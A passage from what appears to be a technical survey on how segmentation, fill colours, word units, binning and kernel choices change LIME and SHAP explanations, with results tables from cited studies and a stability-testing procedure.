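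Mean colour scored lower than the other ten strategies, which all scored nearly the same. The gap grew as the segments became smaller. A small segment is usually almost uniform in colour, so replacing it with its average colour hardly changes it. A picture with every segment "removed" therefore looks like a blurred copy of the original.

Sokol and Flach showed how large the effect can be by cutting a photograph of a husky into 11 segments and hiding all but one.

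| Colour of the ten hidden segments | Probability of "Eskimo dog" |
|---|---|
| nothing hidden | 84% |
| each segment's mean colour | 78% |
| a different random colour for each segment | 56% |
| black | 15% |

If the effects of the ten segments added up, their coefficients would sum to 0.06 with mean colour and 0.69 with black, for the same classifier and dog. Random colours give a result in between because the boundaries between segments stay visible and often follow the dog's outline.

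A bigger drop doesn't prove that a colour is better, though. The probability may fall because the paint has hidden the evidence or because it has confused the network, and the squared error doesn't distinguish the two. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) examined the labels that a classifier gave to 100,000 of LIME's grey-masked samples, made from 200 photographs. The labels were concentrated in a few classes such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze". When a generative model filled the gaps with plausible content instead, the labels were spread almost evenly over many classes. Grey paint therefore adds evidence for other classes as well as removing evidence about the subject.

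A solid colour can also resemble the subject. Sokol and Flach found that white and black did equally well on average in their experiments, but they warn that white may hide little in a snowy scene and that blue may suggest sky or water. They do not settle which colour is neutral, and they recommend testing the options on the images and model in question.

Sokol and Flach's results also led them to doubt LIME's well-known demonstration with wolves and snow. By default, LIME "removes" a patch of snow by filling it with its average colour, which is off-white. The patch still looks like snow, so LIME may miss its effect on the prediction. This is a good reason to avoid the default colour, and Garreau and Mardaoui's formula supports this argument. I find it less convincing as an objection to the demonstration, because a replacement that looks like snow should make the coefficient for snow too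 small, yet the explanations did point to the snow. Sokol and Flach also didn't rerun the original classifier. The greater danger is that someone sees no weight on a background and concludes that the model ignores it.

### How finely to cut a picture

Segments can also be too small. Garreau and Mardaoui show this with a black box that returns 1 if every pixel of a given shape is bright and 0 otherwise. Suppose LIME paints hidden segments black and uses a wide kernel. If the shape lies inside one segment, that segment gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape crosses $p$ segments, each gets about $1/2^{p-1}$, because hiding one changes the output only in samples that show the other $p-1$. With four segments, each coefficient is about 0.125, although hiding any one of them in the original picture would change the output from 1 to 0. The coefficients shrink even if only a tiny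 part of the shape crosses a boundary.

More segments also mean more coefficients to estimate from the same number of samples. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tested this on scanned pages. They trained a ResNet-50 on 320,000 documents and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, painting hidden segments black.

They compared SLIC and quickshift, the package's default segmentation algorithm, with regular grids and with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text. Rerun agreement is the rank correlation between explanations of the same page from different random samples. The insertion score is high if the prediction recovers quickly as the top-ranked segments reappear on a hidden page. The deletion score is low if the prediction drops quickly as those segments disappear from the full page.

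| Segments | Rerun agreement | Surrogate's $R^2$ | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and whole background | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

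The table only partly supports Telnoff and colleagues' view that the better results come from segments that follow the structure of a document. The most stable explanations came from the 4 × 4 grid, which cuts through lines of text but has only 16 segments. Text boxes combined with a fine grid were less stable than SLIC. The number of segments seems to matter more for stability than their meaning, but the experiment can't fully separate the two because they changed together.

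The text boxes had the best insertion and deletion scores, but they leave the background out of the vector. Adding the background as a single extra segment cut the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179.

The kernel also affects stability, and published accounts of it differ. The vanishing weights that Tan and colleagues calculated in their GLIME work result from using the straight-line distance between vectors. Garreau and Mardaoui describe the package as using cosine distance, which is $1-\sqrt{1-s}$ for a picture with a share $s$ of its segments hidden. With cosine distance and the same default width of 0.25, a half-hidden picture has a weight of 0.50. Instability under straight-line distance is therefore weak evidence of instability under cosine distance.

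The choice of segments can also determine whether an explanation reveals a flaw. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that differ by class, and earlier studies found that networks use the codes as a shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand. On 15 of them, the explanation with text boxes ranked the code first. SLIC put the code among its top five segments on only five of those 15 pages, and the code's average rank on the other ten was about 39. SLIC tends to merge a small code with the paper around it, which dilutes the code's effect.

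The comparison somewhat favours text boxes because Telnoff and colleagues selected the 15 pages by the text-box result, which leaves out any codes that SLIC found and the boxes missed. Even so, an auditor using SLIC would probably have overlooked the shortcut on those ten pages.

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, concluded more broadly that the choice of segmentation and smoothing affects explanation quality more than the method of altering the picture. Developers of LIME variants have accordingly worked on the segments. Knab and colleagues describe one variant that finds segments with Segment Anything, a large pre-trained segmentation model, and another that separates a music recording into piano, vocals and drums before segmenting it. Sokol and Flach suggest merging all background pieces into one component, even where they don't touch.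 The explanation then shows whether the background matters, but not which part of it does.

### Deleting words

Text is the easiest case because it is already divided into words and most text models accept a shorter input. The choice of unit still changes the explanation. Sokol and Flach suggest including groups of words, which would help with "This is not bad." If "not bad" is one unit, a single coefficient can represent the whole effect of the phrase. However, it is hard to know in advance which words to group.

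For text, the lime package uses one Boolean feature for each distinct word. To make each altered text, it picks how many words to remove, with every number equally likely, then picks that many at random and deletes all their occurrences (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). If a review praises the "good" food and complains that the service was not "good", both occurrences are deleted together and share one coefficient. The procedure only deletes words, so an explanation can't show what adding a word would do.

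Mardaoui and Garreau analysed LIME on two kinds of simple model. One was a decision tree that returned 1 if a restaurant review contained "food", or both "about" and "everything". LIME gave these three words clearly positive coefficients and the others coefficients near zero. The other kind was a linear model of TF-IDF scores, which are high for words that are frequent in a document and rare elsewhere. With a wide kernel, the coefficient of word $j$ is roughly

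$$\beta_j \approx 1.36\,\lambda_j\,\phi_j$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the model's weight and $\phi_j$ is the word's score in the original text. The factor isn't 1 because the scores of a document are rescaled to a fixed overall length. Deleting some words therefore raises the scores of those that remain, so even a clean deletion changes the model's input in more than one place.

The kernel width can reverse a coefficient's sign here too. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose the width.

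### Words, subwords and masks in language models

Explanations of language models use the same vectors, with one entry for each word or, in a long prompt, perhaps one for each passage. LIME also needs a number to predict, which a model that writes free text doesn't return directly. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, describes one solution, TokenSHAP, which masks parts of a prompt and measures how much the meaning of the answer changes. This is slow because the model has to write a new answer for every altered prompt.

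Delaunay studied typed decision models, a recent kind of language model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers without writing text. LIME and KernelSHAP work on these models unchanged. On the faster models, an explanation based on 512 altered inputs took 13 to 54 seconds on a desktop graphics card.

The November 2026 audit compared words with subwords, the fragments into which a language model splits its input. A blood pressure reading such as "68/40" may become several fragments that mean little to a reader. The audit also compared deleting a unit with replacing it with a mask placeholder. It used one model with 0.8 billion parameters and 100 inputs, of which 60 asked whether one sentence follows from another and 40 asked how urgently a patient needs care.

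Delaunay scored each explanation by removing the top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of units and averaging the fall in the probability of the original answer. A larger fall means the model relied more on the top-ranked units. The table gives the scores for LIME.

| Task and question | Words, deleted | Words, masked | Subwords, deleted | Subwords, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, three options | 0.663 | 0.577 | 0.668 | 0.567 |
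| Sentence pairs, yes or no | 0.569 | 0.475 | 0.556 | 0.454 |
| Patients, three options | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.459 | 0.398 |
| Patients, yes or no | 0.455 | 0.405 | 0.450 | 0.397 |

When units were deleted, switching from words to subwords changed the scores of LIME and the three other attribution methods by at most 0.02, but random rankings' scores rose more. On the three-option patient question, deleting random units lowered the probability by 0.056 with words and 0.101 with subwords, perhaps because losing one fragment can spoil a whole word. LIME therefore beat random rankings by less with subwords. Words are also easier to read, so they seem the better default for this model.

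Masking had a larger effect, lowering LIME's score on the three-option sentence question from 0.663 to 0.577 and raising the score of a random ranking from 0.195 to 0.297. Delaunay argues that the placeholder disturbs this type of model wherever it appears, because it wasn't in the original training data. But he made all the rankings by deletion and used masking only to rescore them, which gives deletion an advantage. The experiment doesn't show how good an explanation would be if LIME used masks from the start, and a model trained to fill in masked words might respond differently.

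An additive model can fit poorly even when each Boolean vector maps back to exactly one text. On the yes-or-no sentence question, an additive model of the probabilities had a median weighted $R^2$ of only 0.028. Each vector gave one text, and the decision models returned identical outputs for identical inputs, so the misfit comes from words whose effects depend on one another.

Delaunay tested such dependence directly by giving six decision models explicit rules, such as treating a case as urgent if the patient's note contains a certain code word. For a rule with n code words, he then checked what share of the n top-ranked words were code words.

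| Rule | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| one code word | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| both of two code words | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| either of two code words | 0.744 | 0.982 |
| any of three code words | 0.494 | 0.968 |

LIME did badly when any one of the code words was enough to determine the answer. If a note contains three such words, deleting one or two of them changes nothing. Their effect appears only in samples missing all three, and LIME's kernel gives less weight to texts with many deletions. KernelSHAP gives high weight to nearly empty texts as well as nearly complete ones, and in a nearly empty text a single code word can change the answer. This is probably why KernelSHAP recovered almost all the code words.

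Deleting words also leaves broken sentences, which a model may handle unpredictably. LIME-LLM, a 2026 method that Delaunay describes, has a language model write fluent alternatives instead. These take extra time to generate and can differ from run to run, so a vector no longer stands for exactly one text. The explanation therefore regains some of the randomness that LIME has with tables.

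## Testing whether an explanation depends on the representation

Two LIME explanations of the same prediction can differ for at least three reasons. Changing the random seed gives LIME different samples. Changing the bins inside the explainer means the coefficients describe differences between different groups, although the black box does not change. Changing the bins in the data that the black box receives can change its outputs, and if it does, a different explanation may be correct.

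A study that varies one of these gives little evidence about the other two. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) binned the black box's input in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. Patel also binned the input, and reran each explainer with new seeds to see how much explanations change when only the seed does. Goode and Hofmann (2021) varied LIME's settings but not the input in *Visual diagnostics of an explainer model*. Goode's notes and slides from that project cover both new bins and new seeds.

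### Binning the model's input

Hwang and colleagues studied SHAP, the family of Shapley-value methods that includes KernelSHAP. They used two sets of US survey records from Virginia in 2018. One has eight attributes for 46,144 people and is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The other has 16 attributes for 25,524 people and is used to predict whether someone has public health insurance. The models were XGBoost classifiers, which add up the outputs of many decision trees.

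Their most striking example is one person from the income data. They kept the trained model and the explainer fixed, divided age into 12 equal-width intervals, and replaced the person's age with the median age in its interval. The weight of age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from the most important attribute to the fifth most important. Both explanations were consistent with the model's decision.

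Hwang and colleagues explain the effect with an imaginary loan applicant aged 30. If most applicants are older, 30 is an unusual value and may get a large weight, while the bin "below 50" describes nearly everyone and gets a small one. They also show a 22-year-old from the insurance data whose age had almost no weight after binning.

Each of the 12 intervals is only about six years wide, though, if they run from 17 to 94, the limits that Hwang and colleagues use elsewhere. A change of at most six years removed more than half of the weight, which suggests that the model's output changes steeply around that person's age. The smaller weight may therefore accurately describe how the model treats someone a few years older or younger.

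In another set of experiments, Hwang and colleagues trained a new model for each binning of age. With more bins, age became more important on average. Its rank changed by as much as 20 places for some people, and it often fell by three to five places where it had been the top attribute. These results reflect changes in the model as well as in the explanation, because a model trained on coarse ages has less information about age and may rely on it less. Still, a company that chooses how to represent its data can hide a protected attribute's influence from an auditor.

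Hwang and colleagues didn't compare these changes with the variation between reruns, so the smaller changes are hard to judge. A fall from 0.99 to 0.37 is probably too large to be noise.

### A frozen forest and a baseline for noise

Patel made the comparison for both KernelSHAP and LIME. The black box was a random forest of 200 trees, trained on 12 attributes of the Adult data and then frozen. Patel explained its predictions for the same 120 held-out people under every condition.

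Patel changed only age, dividing it into 3, 5 or 10 bins and replacing each age with the midpoint of its bin. The bins had either equal widths or equal numbers of people (quantile bins). With three equal-width bins, the forest receives 29.2 as the age of our 39-year-old man. With three quantile bins, the top bin runs from 44 to 90, so an age of 45 becomes 67.

To measure seed noise, Patel explained the unbinned data with three seeds for KernelSHAP and five for LIME. The weight of age typically differed between runs by 0.0003 for KernelSHAP and by 0.0022 for LIME. The methods use different units, but as a share of each explanation's total weight, LIME's noise was still about five times larger.

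The ratio in the table is the typical change caused by binning divided by the same explainer's seed noise. A ratio of 1 means that binning changed the weight of age as much as a new seed does.

| Binning of age | KernelSHAP ratio | LIME ratio | Predicted classes that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 equal-width bins | 59.4 | 3.23 | 5.8% |
| 5 equal-width bins | 9.1 | 0.59 | 1.7% |
| 10 equal-width bins | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
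| 3 quantile bins | 17.0 | 1.15 | 1.7% |
| 5 quantile bins | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 10 quantile bins | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% |

KernelSHAP's result exceeded its noise in all six conditions, while LIME's did so in only two, both with three bins. LIME's result for three quantile bins is marginal, because its ratio to the noise fell just below 1 when Patel measured weights as shares of the total.

Binning can have an effect even when the ratio is below 1. For each person, Patel used the same seed before and after binning, so LIME drew the same samples both times and only the forest's outputs could differ. Most of the random variation cancels in that comparison, but none of it cancels in the noise baseline, which compares different seeds. At a ratio of 0.59, someone comparing two runs with different seeds could not tell the effect from noise. Averaging over several runs would reveal it, because the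 noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. About three runs before binning and three after would bring the noise down to the size of the effect, and at a ratio of 0.10 it would take about a hundred of each.

A ratio above 1 also doesn't mean that a change is important. KernelSHAP's noise was so small that a change of 0.0012, about a tenth of a percentage point, was 3.4 times the noise. With three equal-width bins, the typical change was 0.0215, or about two percentage points, which could matter to someone deciding how much age counted.

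Checks on the forest's predictions would have missed most of these changes in the explanations. Binning flipped the predicted class for between 0.8% and 5.8% of people. The forest's ROC-AUC, which measures how well it ranks high earners above low earners, fell from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst. For between 45% and 94% of people, the predicted class stayed the same, but KernelSHAP's weight for age changed by an amount larger than 95% of the differences between random seeds.

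Binning barely changed the rankings of attributes. The median rank correlation between explanations before and after binning was at least 0.979, and the top three attributes typically stayed the same. For LIME, the correlation was at least 0.986 after binning but only 0.944 between two seeds on unchanged data. The correlation was higher after binning because that comparison again used the same seeds, while the baseline used different ones, not because binning made LIME more stable.

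### What moved the two explainers

In Patel's design, an explanation can change only if binning changes the forest's outputs. In KernelSHAP's altered rows, age comes either from the explained row $x$ or from a background row, so binning it before combining the rows gives the same result as binning it afterwards. If $q$ is the binning step, $f$ the forest and $B$ the set of background rows, then

$$\text{KernelSHAP}(f \circ q,\; x,\; B) = \text{KernelSHAP}(f,\; q(x),\; q(B))$$

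On the left side, a binning step comes before the forest. The right side is the explanation of the original forest for a person with a different age, against background people whose ages have also changed. Patel checked 12 people under two binnings, and the two sides agreed exactly.

LIME has no such identity, because it draws its samples and fits its line on unbinned ages while the forest responds to binned ones. But with a shared seed, only the forest's outputs change. If a binning left those outputs the same on every sampled row, neither explainer's explanation would change. The experiment therefore measures how strongly each explanation changes when the forest's response to age changes, and it can't isolate the effect of describing an unchanged response in different units.

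Patel offers three possible reasons why KernelSHAP registered more, but the experiment can't distinguish between them. KernelSHAP's values must add up to the difference between this prediction and the average, so any change in the prediction has to change the value it gives at least one attribute. In LIME, the surrogate's constant term can absorb the change instead. In keeping with this, changes in KernelSHAP's weight for age were moderately to strongly correlated with changes in the prediction (0.42 to 0.76), while changes in LIME's weight were nearly uncorrelated with them.

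LIME's straight line may also smooth the effect away. Rounding age to ten midpoints turns a gradual rise into a staircase of the same overall height, and a line fitted through the staircase has nearly the same slope as before. Alternatively, the effect may be as large as KernelSHAP's but hidden by LIME's noise. Patel suggests narrowing the kernel to tell these explanations apart. Once the neighbourhood is smaller than a bin, the line can no longer average over several steps, so the effect should appear if smoothing was hiding it.

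Patel also trained a second forest with age in five quantile bins and explained its predictions for 60 people. For both methods, the explanations changed about twice as much as they had with the frozen forest. This suggests that retraining may account for a good part of the changes in Hwang and colleagues' experiments with new models. But training a second forest on unbinned ages might also have changed the explanations, so the result isn't proof.

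### Why a better fit is not a truer explanation

Patel switched off LIME's own binning for the main test. With the default quartile bins on, the test would have compared two binned versions of age, with no unbinned version as a control. The ratios in the table therefore apply to raw-value coefficients and don't measure the effect of LIME's default bins.

A separate run with LIME's default bins gave a better fit, with a median surrogate $R^2$ of about 0.62, compared with 0.545 with binning off. The better fit alone is not a good reason to prefer the binned explanation. The two figures come from different samples, because switching binning off also changes how LIME draws numerical values. $R^2$ also measures only how well each surrogate predicts the outputs, not what its coefficients might suggest to a reader.

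The one-attribute model from earlier, which returns 1 when x is above 3 and 0 otherwise, shows that a better fit can come with a worse explanation. Suppose the samples are spread evenly from −10 to 10, the kernel is wide, and we explain x = 3.5, where the output is 1. With a single cut at 4, the binned surrogate has an $R^2$ of 0.80 and a coefficient of −0.93. It fits well because only the samples between 3 and 4 are on the wrong side of the cut, but these include the case being explained. A straight line through the raw values has an $R^2$ of 0.68, but its positive slope correctly shows that the output is higher for larger x.

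$R^2$ was also insensitive to the changes Patel was looking for. With LIME's binning off, the median $R^2$ stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 across all the binnings of age, including the three equal-width bins that moved LIME's coefficient by more than three times its noise. Although a very low $R^2$ is a good reason to distrust a surrogate, a small improvement does not justify choosing one set of bins over another.

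### Varying LIME's own bins

A gun barrel leaves fine scratches on the bullets it fires. Goode and Hofmann tested LIME on a random forest of 300 trees that predicts whether two sets of scratches came from the same gun, using nine measures of how similar they are. In *An Application of LIME to a Random Forest*, Goode (2019) describes a test set of 364 comparisons, of which the forest got 48 wrong.

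The first explanations, with four quantile bins, made little sense. For one comparison, the forest gave a score of 0 (no match), while LIME's surrogate predicted 0.66 and had an $R^2$ of 0.046. A poster from the project, *Using LIME to Interpret a Random Forest Model*, shows an explanation full of evidence for a match where the forest had predicted a non-match.

Goode then tried the 22 settings listed in *03 applying lime*. Twenty of them use two to six bins of each of four types: quantile bins, equal-width bins, bins from a decision tree fitted to the true answers, and bins from a tree fitted to the forest's scores. The other two don't use bins. Goode ran each setting ten times, so we can compare the effect of new bins with the effect of new seeds.

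A heat map shows the results, with one row per bullet comparison and one column per setting. Each cell's colour shows which attribute LIME ranked first. If explanations were local and independent of the bins, the colour would vary from row to row but stay the same across each row. With equal-width bins, Goode found that LIME tended to rank the same attribute first for every comparison, and that this attribute changed with the number of bins. With quantile bins, the top attribute varied between comparisons, but it also depended on the number of bins.

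The cut points help explain this. One of the nine measures is the correlation between the two scratch patterns, which ranges from 0.01 to 0.98 in the training data. Its quartile cuts are at 0.21, 0.27 and 0.35, but a tree fitted to the true answers cuts at 0.49, 0.58, 0.69 and 0.78, so all four useful thresholds lie inside the top quartile bin. Because only about 1.5% of the comparisons used to train the forest are matches, the quartiles mostly reflect the non-matches. With two equal-width bins, the cut is at 0.50, almost exactly the tree's lowest cut, and LIME most often ranked this measure first. An attribute can thus rank first because one of its cuts happens to fall near a useful threshold.

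Changing the random seed affected the top attribute less than changing the number of bins did. In Goode's notes, *04 assessing lime*, ten runs with the same setting produced an average of close to one distinct top attribute per comparison for several settings, and about two at most. Across different numbers of bins, agreement on the top attribute was slight to fair, even for quantile bins, which did best. Goode measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and can be misleadingly low when nearly every case has the same top attribute, so the heat map is better evidence than the kappa values.

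Which bins fit best depended on the measure. In the notes, tree-based bins usually gave the smallest squared error between the surrogate's prediction and the forest's for the comparisons being explained. But they had the lowest average $R^2$, which measures fit over LIME's samples, and two quantile bins had the highest. In Goode's slides, however, bins from the forest's scores usually had the highest $R^2$ among the binned options. Goode and Hofmann didn't consider $R^2$ very helpful for judging the explanations.

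These figures are preliminary because the notes used the wrong training data for the forest, as the project's page, *LIME Research*, warns. Goode and Hofmann's published article uses the correct data and still reports that the explanations depend on LIME's settings and that the surrogate oversimplifies the forest. Together with the exact calculations for linear models, these results are good evidence that bins alone can change an explanation, but one forensic dataset can't show how often they do so elsewhere.

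### A testing procedure

The steps below test whether an explanation is stable, not whether it is correct. As Patel points out, an explainer that always returned the same numbers would be perfectly stable. The kernel width and the package should stay the same throughout. *OptiLIME* (2020) reports that different widths can give substantially different explanations. Switching packages can also change the representation, since *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* notes that the R package iml, for example, has no binning step.

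1. Repeat the explanation with new seeds. Ten runs with identical settings give 45 pairs to compare. For each attribute, the median difference between two runs is the seed noise, and a difference larger than 95% of the pairs counts as large. The explanation fails if a coefficient that matters to the reader changes sign between runs, or if attributes keep entering and leaving the list. Drawing four times as many samples should roughly halve the noise.

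2. Change the number and type of bins. Try two to six quantile bins, the same numbers of equal-width bins, and cuts from a tree fitted to the black box's predictions. In R, the package that Goode (2021), in *goodekat/limeaid*, provides can run LIME with several settings and plot the results. Use several seeds for each setting, because new bins change LIME's samples even when the seed stays the same. Some change in size is normal, since "35 to 50" and "37 to 48" define different comparisons. The explanation fails if a coefficient changes sign or disappears, and the change is larger than the seed noise. If many cases are available, also look for a top attribute that changes with the bins but hardly varies from case to case.

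3. Move the case just across each nearby cut. For the 39-year-old man, this means explaining the same record with an age of 37, then 49, and then with 41 weekly hours instead of 40. His capital gain of $2,174 has no nearby cut, since the only one is at zero. Use the same seed each time, so that LIME draws the same artificial people and only the matches change. Record the black box's output too. If it hardly moves while the coefficient jumps or changes sign, the explanation is reacting to the cut. It is also worth reading the black box's output at every age from 38 to 48. A jump inside that range is a failure of a different kind, because LIME gives everyone in the bin the same explanation.

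4. Switch binning off. In the Python package the option is "discretize_continuous", and in the R package it is "bin_continuous". Compare signs first, because a raw-value coefficient is a slope and its size isn't comparable with a difference between bins. A coefficient near zero with bins and a clear slope without them suggests that the other bins have cancelled each other out. The reverse pattern can occur when the output peaks or dips in the middle of the attribute's range, and then the slope is the misleading one. Goode found that the settings without bins gave very different results from the binned ones, so disagreement is likely. Plotting the black box's output against the attribute, with the rest of the row fixed, shows which description is closer for this case.

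5. Compare signs and sizes as well as ranks in every step. Rankings normally use absolute size, so an attribute whose coefficient goes from −0.08 to +0.05 may keep its place although its meaning has reversed. A coefficient can also halve without changing rank if the next one is much smaller. The failure to look for is a nearly perfect rank correlation alongside a large change in a coefficient, as Patel found for KernelSHAP with three equal-width bins.

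## Explaining with raw values or a decision tree instead

A LIME user who distrusts the bins can turn discretisation off. The surrogate then receives age as a number of years instead of a match or mismatch with a bin, while categories such as marital status still become zeros and ones. This setting also changes how the package draws samples, measures distance and scales the coefficients.

### What the package does without bins

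Without bins, the package draws each numerical value from a Gaussian with the mean and standard deviation of the whole column. Age in the Adult data has a mean of 38.6 years and a standard deviation of 13.6, so about 6% of the samples are younger than 17, the lowest age in the data. The problem is much worse for capital gain, which has a mean of about $1,080 and a standard deviation of about $7,400, so about 44% of the samples have a negative capital gain, which nobody in the data has.

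To measure distance, the package divides each numerical difference by the attribute's standard deviation, squares the result and adds up the squares. A mismatch on a category adds 1 to the sum. The kernel and its default width stay the same. For the earlier example with five attributes, the table shows the weights of people who differ from the 39-year-old man only in age.

| Age | Weight with bins | Weight without bins |
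|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 48 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 90 | 0.84 | 0.08 |

The weights now follow the actual difference in age, so a 90-year-old counts for much less than a 37-year-old.

Without bins, the coefficient of a numerical attribute is a slope, the change in the black box's output per standard deviation of the attribute. For the earlier black box, which adds one percentage point for every year of age, the age coefficient is 0.136 for everyone. Dividing it by the standard deviation of 13.6 years gives back one point per year. With bins, the coefficient was −0.08 for a 37-year-old and +0.05 for a 38-year-old.

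### The link to gradients

The gradient of a function lists its slopes, one for each input. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that a version of LIME without bins estimates an average gradient. Their version, C-LIME, draws samples from a Gaussian centred on the explained row, weights them equally and fits a linear model with no penalty. With unlimited samples, its coefficients are

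$$\beta = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(a, f(a)\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(a)\big], \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(x, \Sigma)$$

where $a$ is a random sample, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the Gaussian and $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the black box.

The first equality is ordinary least squares. With one attribute, the regression slope is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. The second equality is Stein's lemma, by which that ratio equals the function's average slope when the input is Gaussian. SmoothGrad, a method for explaining neural networks, computes the same average from the network's gradients, while C-LIME uses only the model's outputs.

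Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but the second equality fails if the function's output jumps. The black box that returns 1 above 3 and 0 otherwise is flat on both sides of its threshold, so SmoothGrad returns zero everywhere. A regression on samples around x = 4 with a standard deviation of 1 still gives a slope of 0.24, because the samples on the two sides of the threshold have different outputs. The same difference can arise with random forests and other tree models, because their outputs consist entirely of flat pieces and jumps.

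For smooth functions, the theorem also limits how quickly an explanation can change. If the gradient never exceeds $G$ in length and the samples have standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\lVert \beta(x) - \beta(x') \rVert \;\le\; \frac{G}{2\sigma}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

With $G = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, moving a row by a tenth of a standard deviation changes the coefficients by at most 0.025. Binned LIME has no such limit, since a coefficient can change sign when an age goes from 37 to 38. The 0.025 limit assumes unlimited samples, but in tests on small neural networks trained on company bankruptcy and online shopping data, about 100 samples were enough for C-LIME and SmoothGrad to agree closely.

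### A slope and a contrast for the same curve

A slope and a bin contrast can have opposite signs and both be correct. Suppose a black box returns $x^2/100$, and x is spread evenly from −10 to 10. The output is lowest in the middle, as the risk of illness might be at normal blood sugar. The quartile boundaries are −5, 0 and 5. The table compares the slope at each value with the binned coefficient, which is computed with a wide kernel and samples spread evenly within each bin.

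| Value explained | Output | Slope per unit | Binned coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.36 | −0.12 | +0.33 |
| 1 | 0.01 | +0.02 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0.16 | +0.08 | −0.33 |
| 6 | 0.36 | +0.12 | +0.33 |

At x = 4, the slope is positive because a small increase raises the output, but the binned coefficient is negative because values between 0 and 5 have lower outputs on average than values elsewhere. A patient deciding whether to lower her blood sugar needs the slope, while a doctor asking whether her current level counts towards a high risk, compared with other levels, needs something closer to the binned coefficient. Switching off the bins therefore changes what the coefficient measures, and a user who does it to make the same coefficient more accurate will misread the result.

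The slopes in the table belong to a neighbourhood centred on the explained value. By default, the package does not produce such a neighbourhood.

### Samples still follow the whole dataset

Without binning, the samples LIME draws by default do not depend on the row being explained, so the row affects the numerical coefficients almost entirely through the sample weights. If every weight were equal, two people would get the same slopes however different they were. Binned LIME would still distinguish between them, because it compares each person's own bins with the other bins.

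We can work out how local the default weights make the fit. Multiplying the Gaussian from which the package draws an attribute by the Gaussian kernel gives another Gaussian, which describes the weighted samples. Measured in the column's standard deviations, its centre and spread are

$$\text{centre} = \bar{x} + \frac{x - \bar{x}}{1 + w^2}, \qquad \text{spread} = \frac{w}{\sqrt{1 + w^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the column's mean and $w$ is the kernel width. With five attributes, $w^2$ is 2.81, so the centre lies only 26% of the way from the average to the explained value. To explain a prediction for a 90-year-old, LIME therefore fits its line to artificial people whose weighted average age is about 52, with a standard deviation of about 12 years. For the curve above with four other attributes in the table, the reported slope at x = 4 would be 0.02 per unit, although the true slope is 0.08.

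The option "sample_around_instance" centres the samples on the explained row but doesn't change their spread. Half of the samples for the 90-year-old would then be older than anyone in the data. Narrowing the kernel without that option also moves the centre of the weighted samples towards the row. At a width of one third, the centre would reach 85, but only about six of the 5,000 samples are older than 80, so the fit would depend on those few.

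Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) showed the effect in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, using 1,000 points that form two interlocking half-moons, one for each class. They trained a random forest on the points and used LIME to explain its predictions at three places. The forest's boundary between the classes curves, so its slope varies from place to place. LIME's straight boundaries had similar slopes at all three, and one sloped up where the nearest part of the forest's boundary sloped down. Laugel and colleagues concluded that attributes with a global influence hide those that matter only locally. With two attributes, the centre of the weighted samples is less than halfway from the average to the explained point, which would produce this pattern.

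Their alternative, Local Surrogate, searches outwards from the explained row until it finds a point the black box puts in another class. It then draws samples evenly from a ball around that point and fits the surrogate to those samples. To compare methods, Laugel and colleagues measured how well each surrogate reproduced the black box's classes in a small ball around the explained row. The score is an AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

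| Data | LIME | LIME with a narrower kernel | Local Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The narrower kernel helped a lot on data with two attributes but hardly at all on the larger tables, even though Laugel and colleagues tuned it for each dataset. This is good evidence that reweighting samples from the whole dataset is a poor substitute for drawing samples nearby. However, Local Surrogate also changes what is being explained. It describes the nearest place where the decision would change, which may be far from an applicant whom the model rejected by a wide margin, and a model that predicts a number has no such boundary.

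### The reply from bLIMEy

Sokol and colleagues object that these experiments ran LIME with binning disabled, which they say makes the comparison unfair and the improvements hard to generalise. They appear to be right about the setting. Laugel and colleagues describe drawing samples using the mean and standard deviation of the data, which the LIME package does only when binning is off. Their plots also show LIME's boundaries as sloping straight lines, whereas a binned surrogate for two attributes has only four possible outputs, so its boundary would have to follow the edges of the bins.

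The objection means that the result applies only to raw-value LIME, but it doesn't show that default LIME is local. Default LIME, which bins features, also fits mostly to samples outside the explained box, and its weights fall just as gradually. The bins add a comparison tied to the explained row's own range. Sokol and colleagues argue that without binning, LIME depends entirely on its sampling and its kernel for locality.

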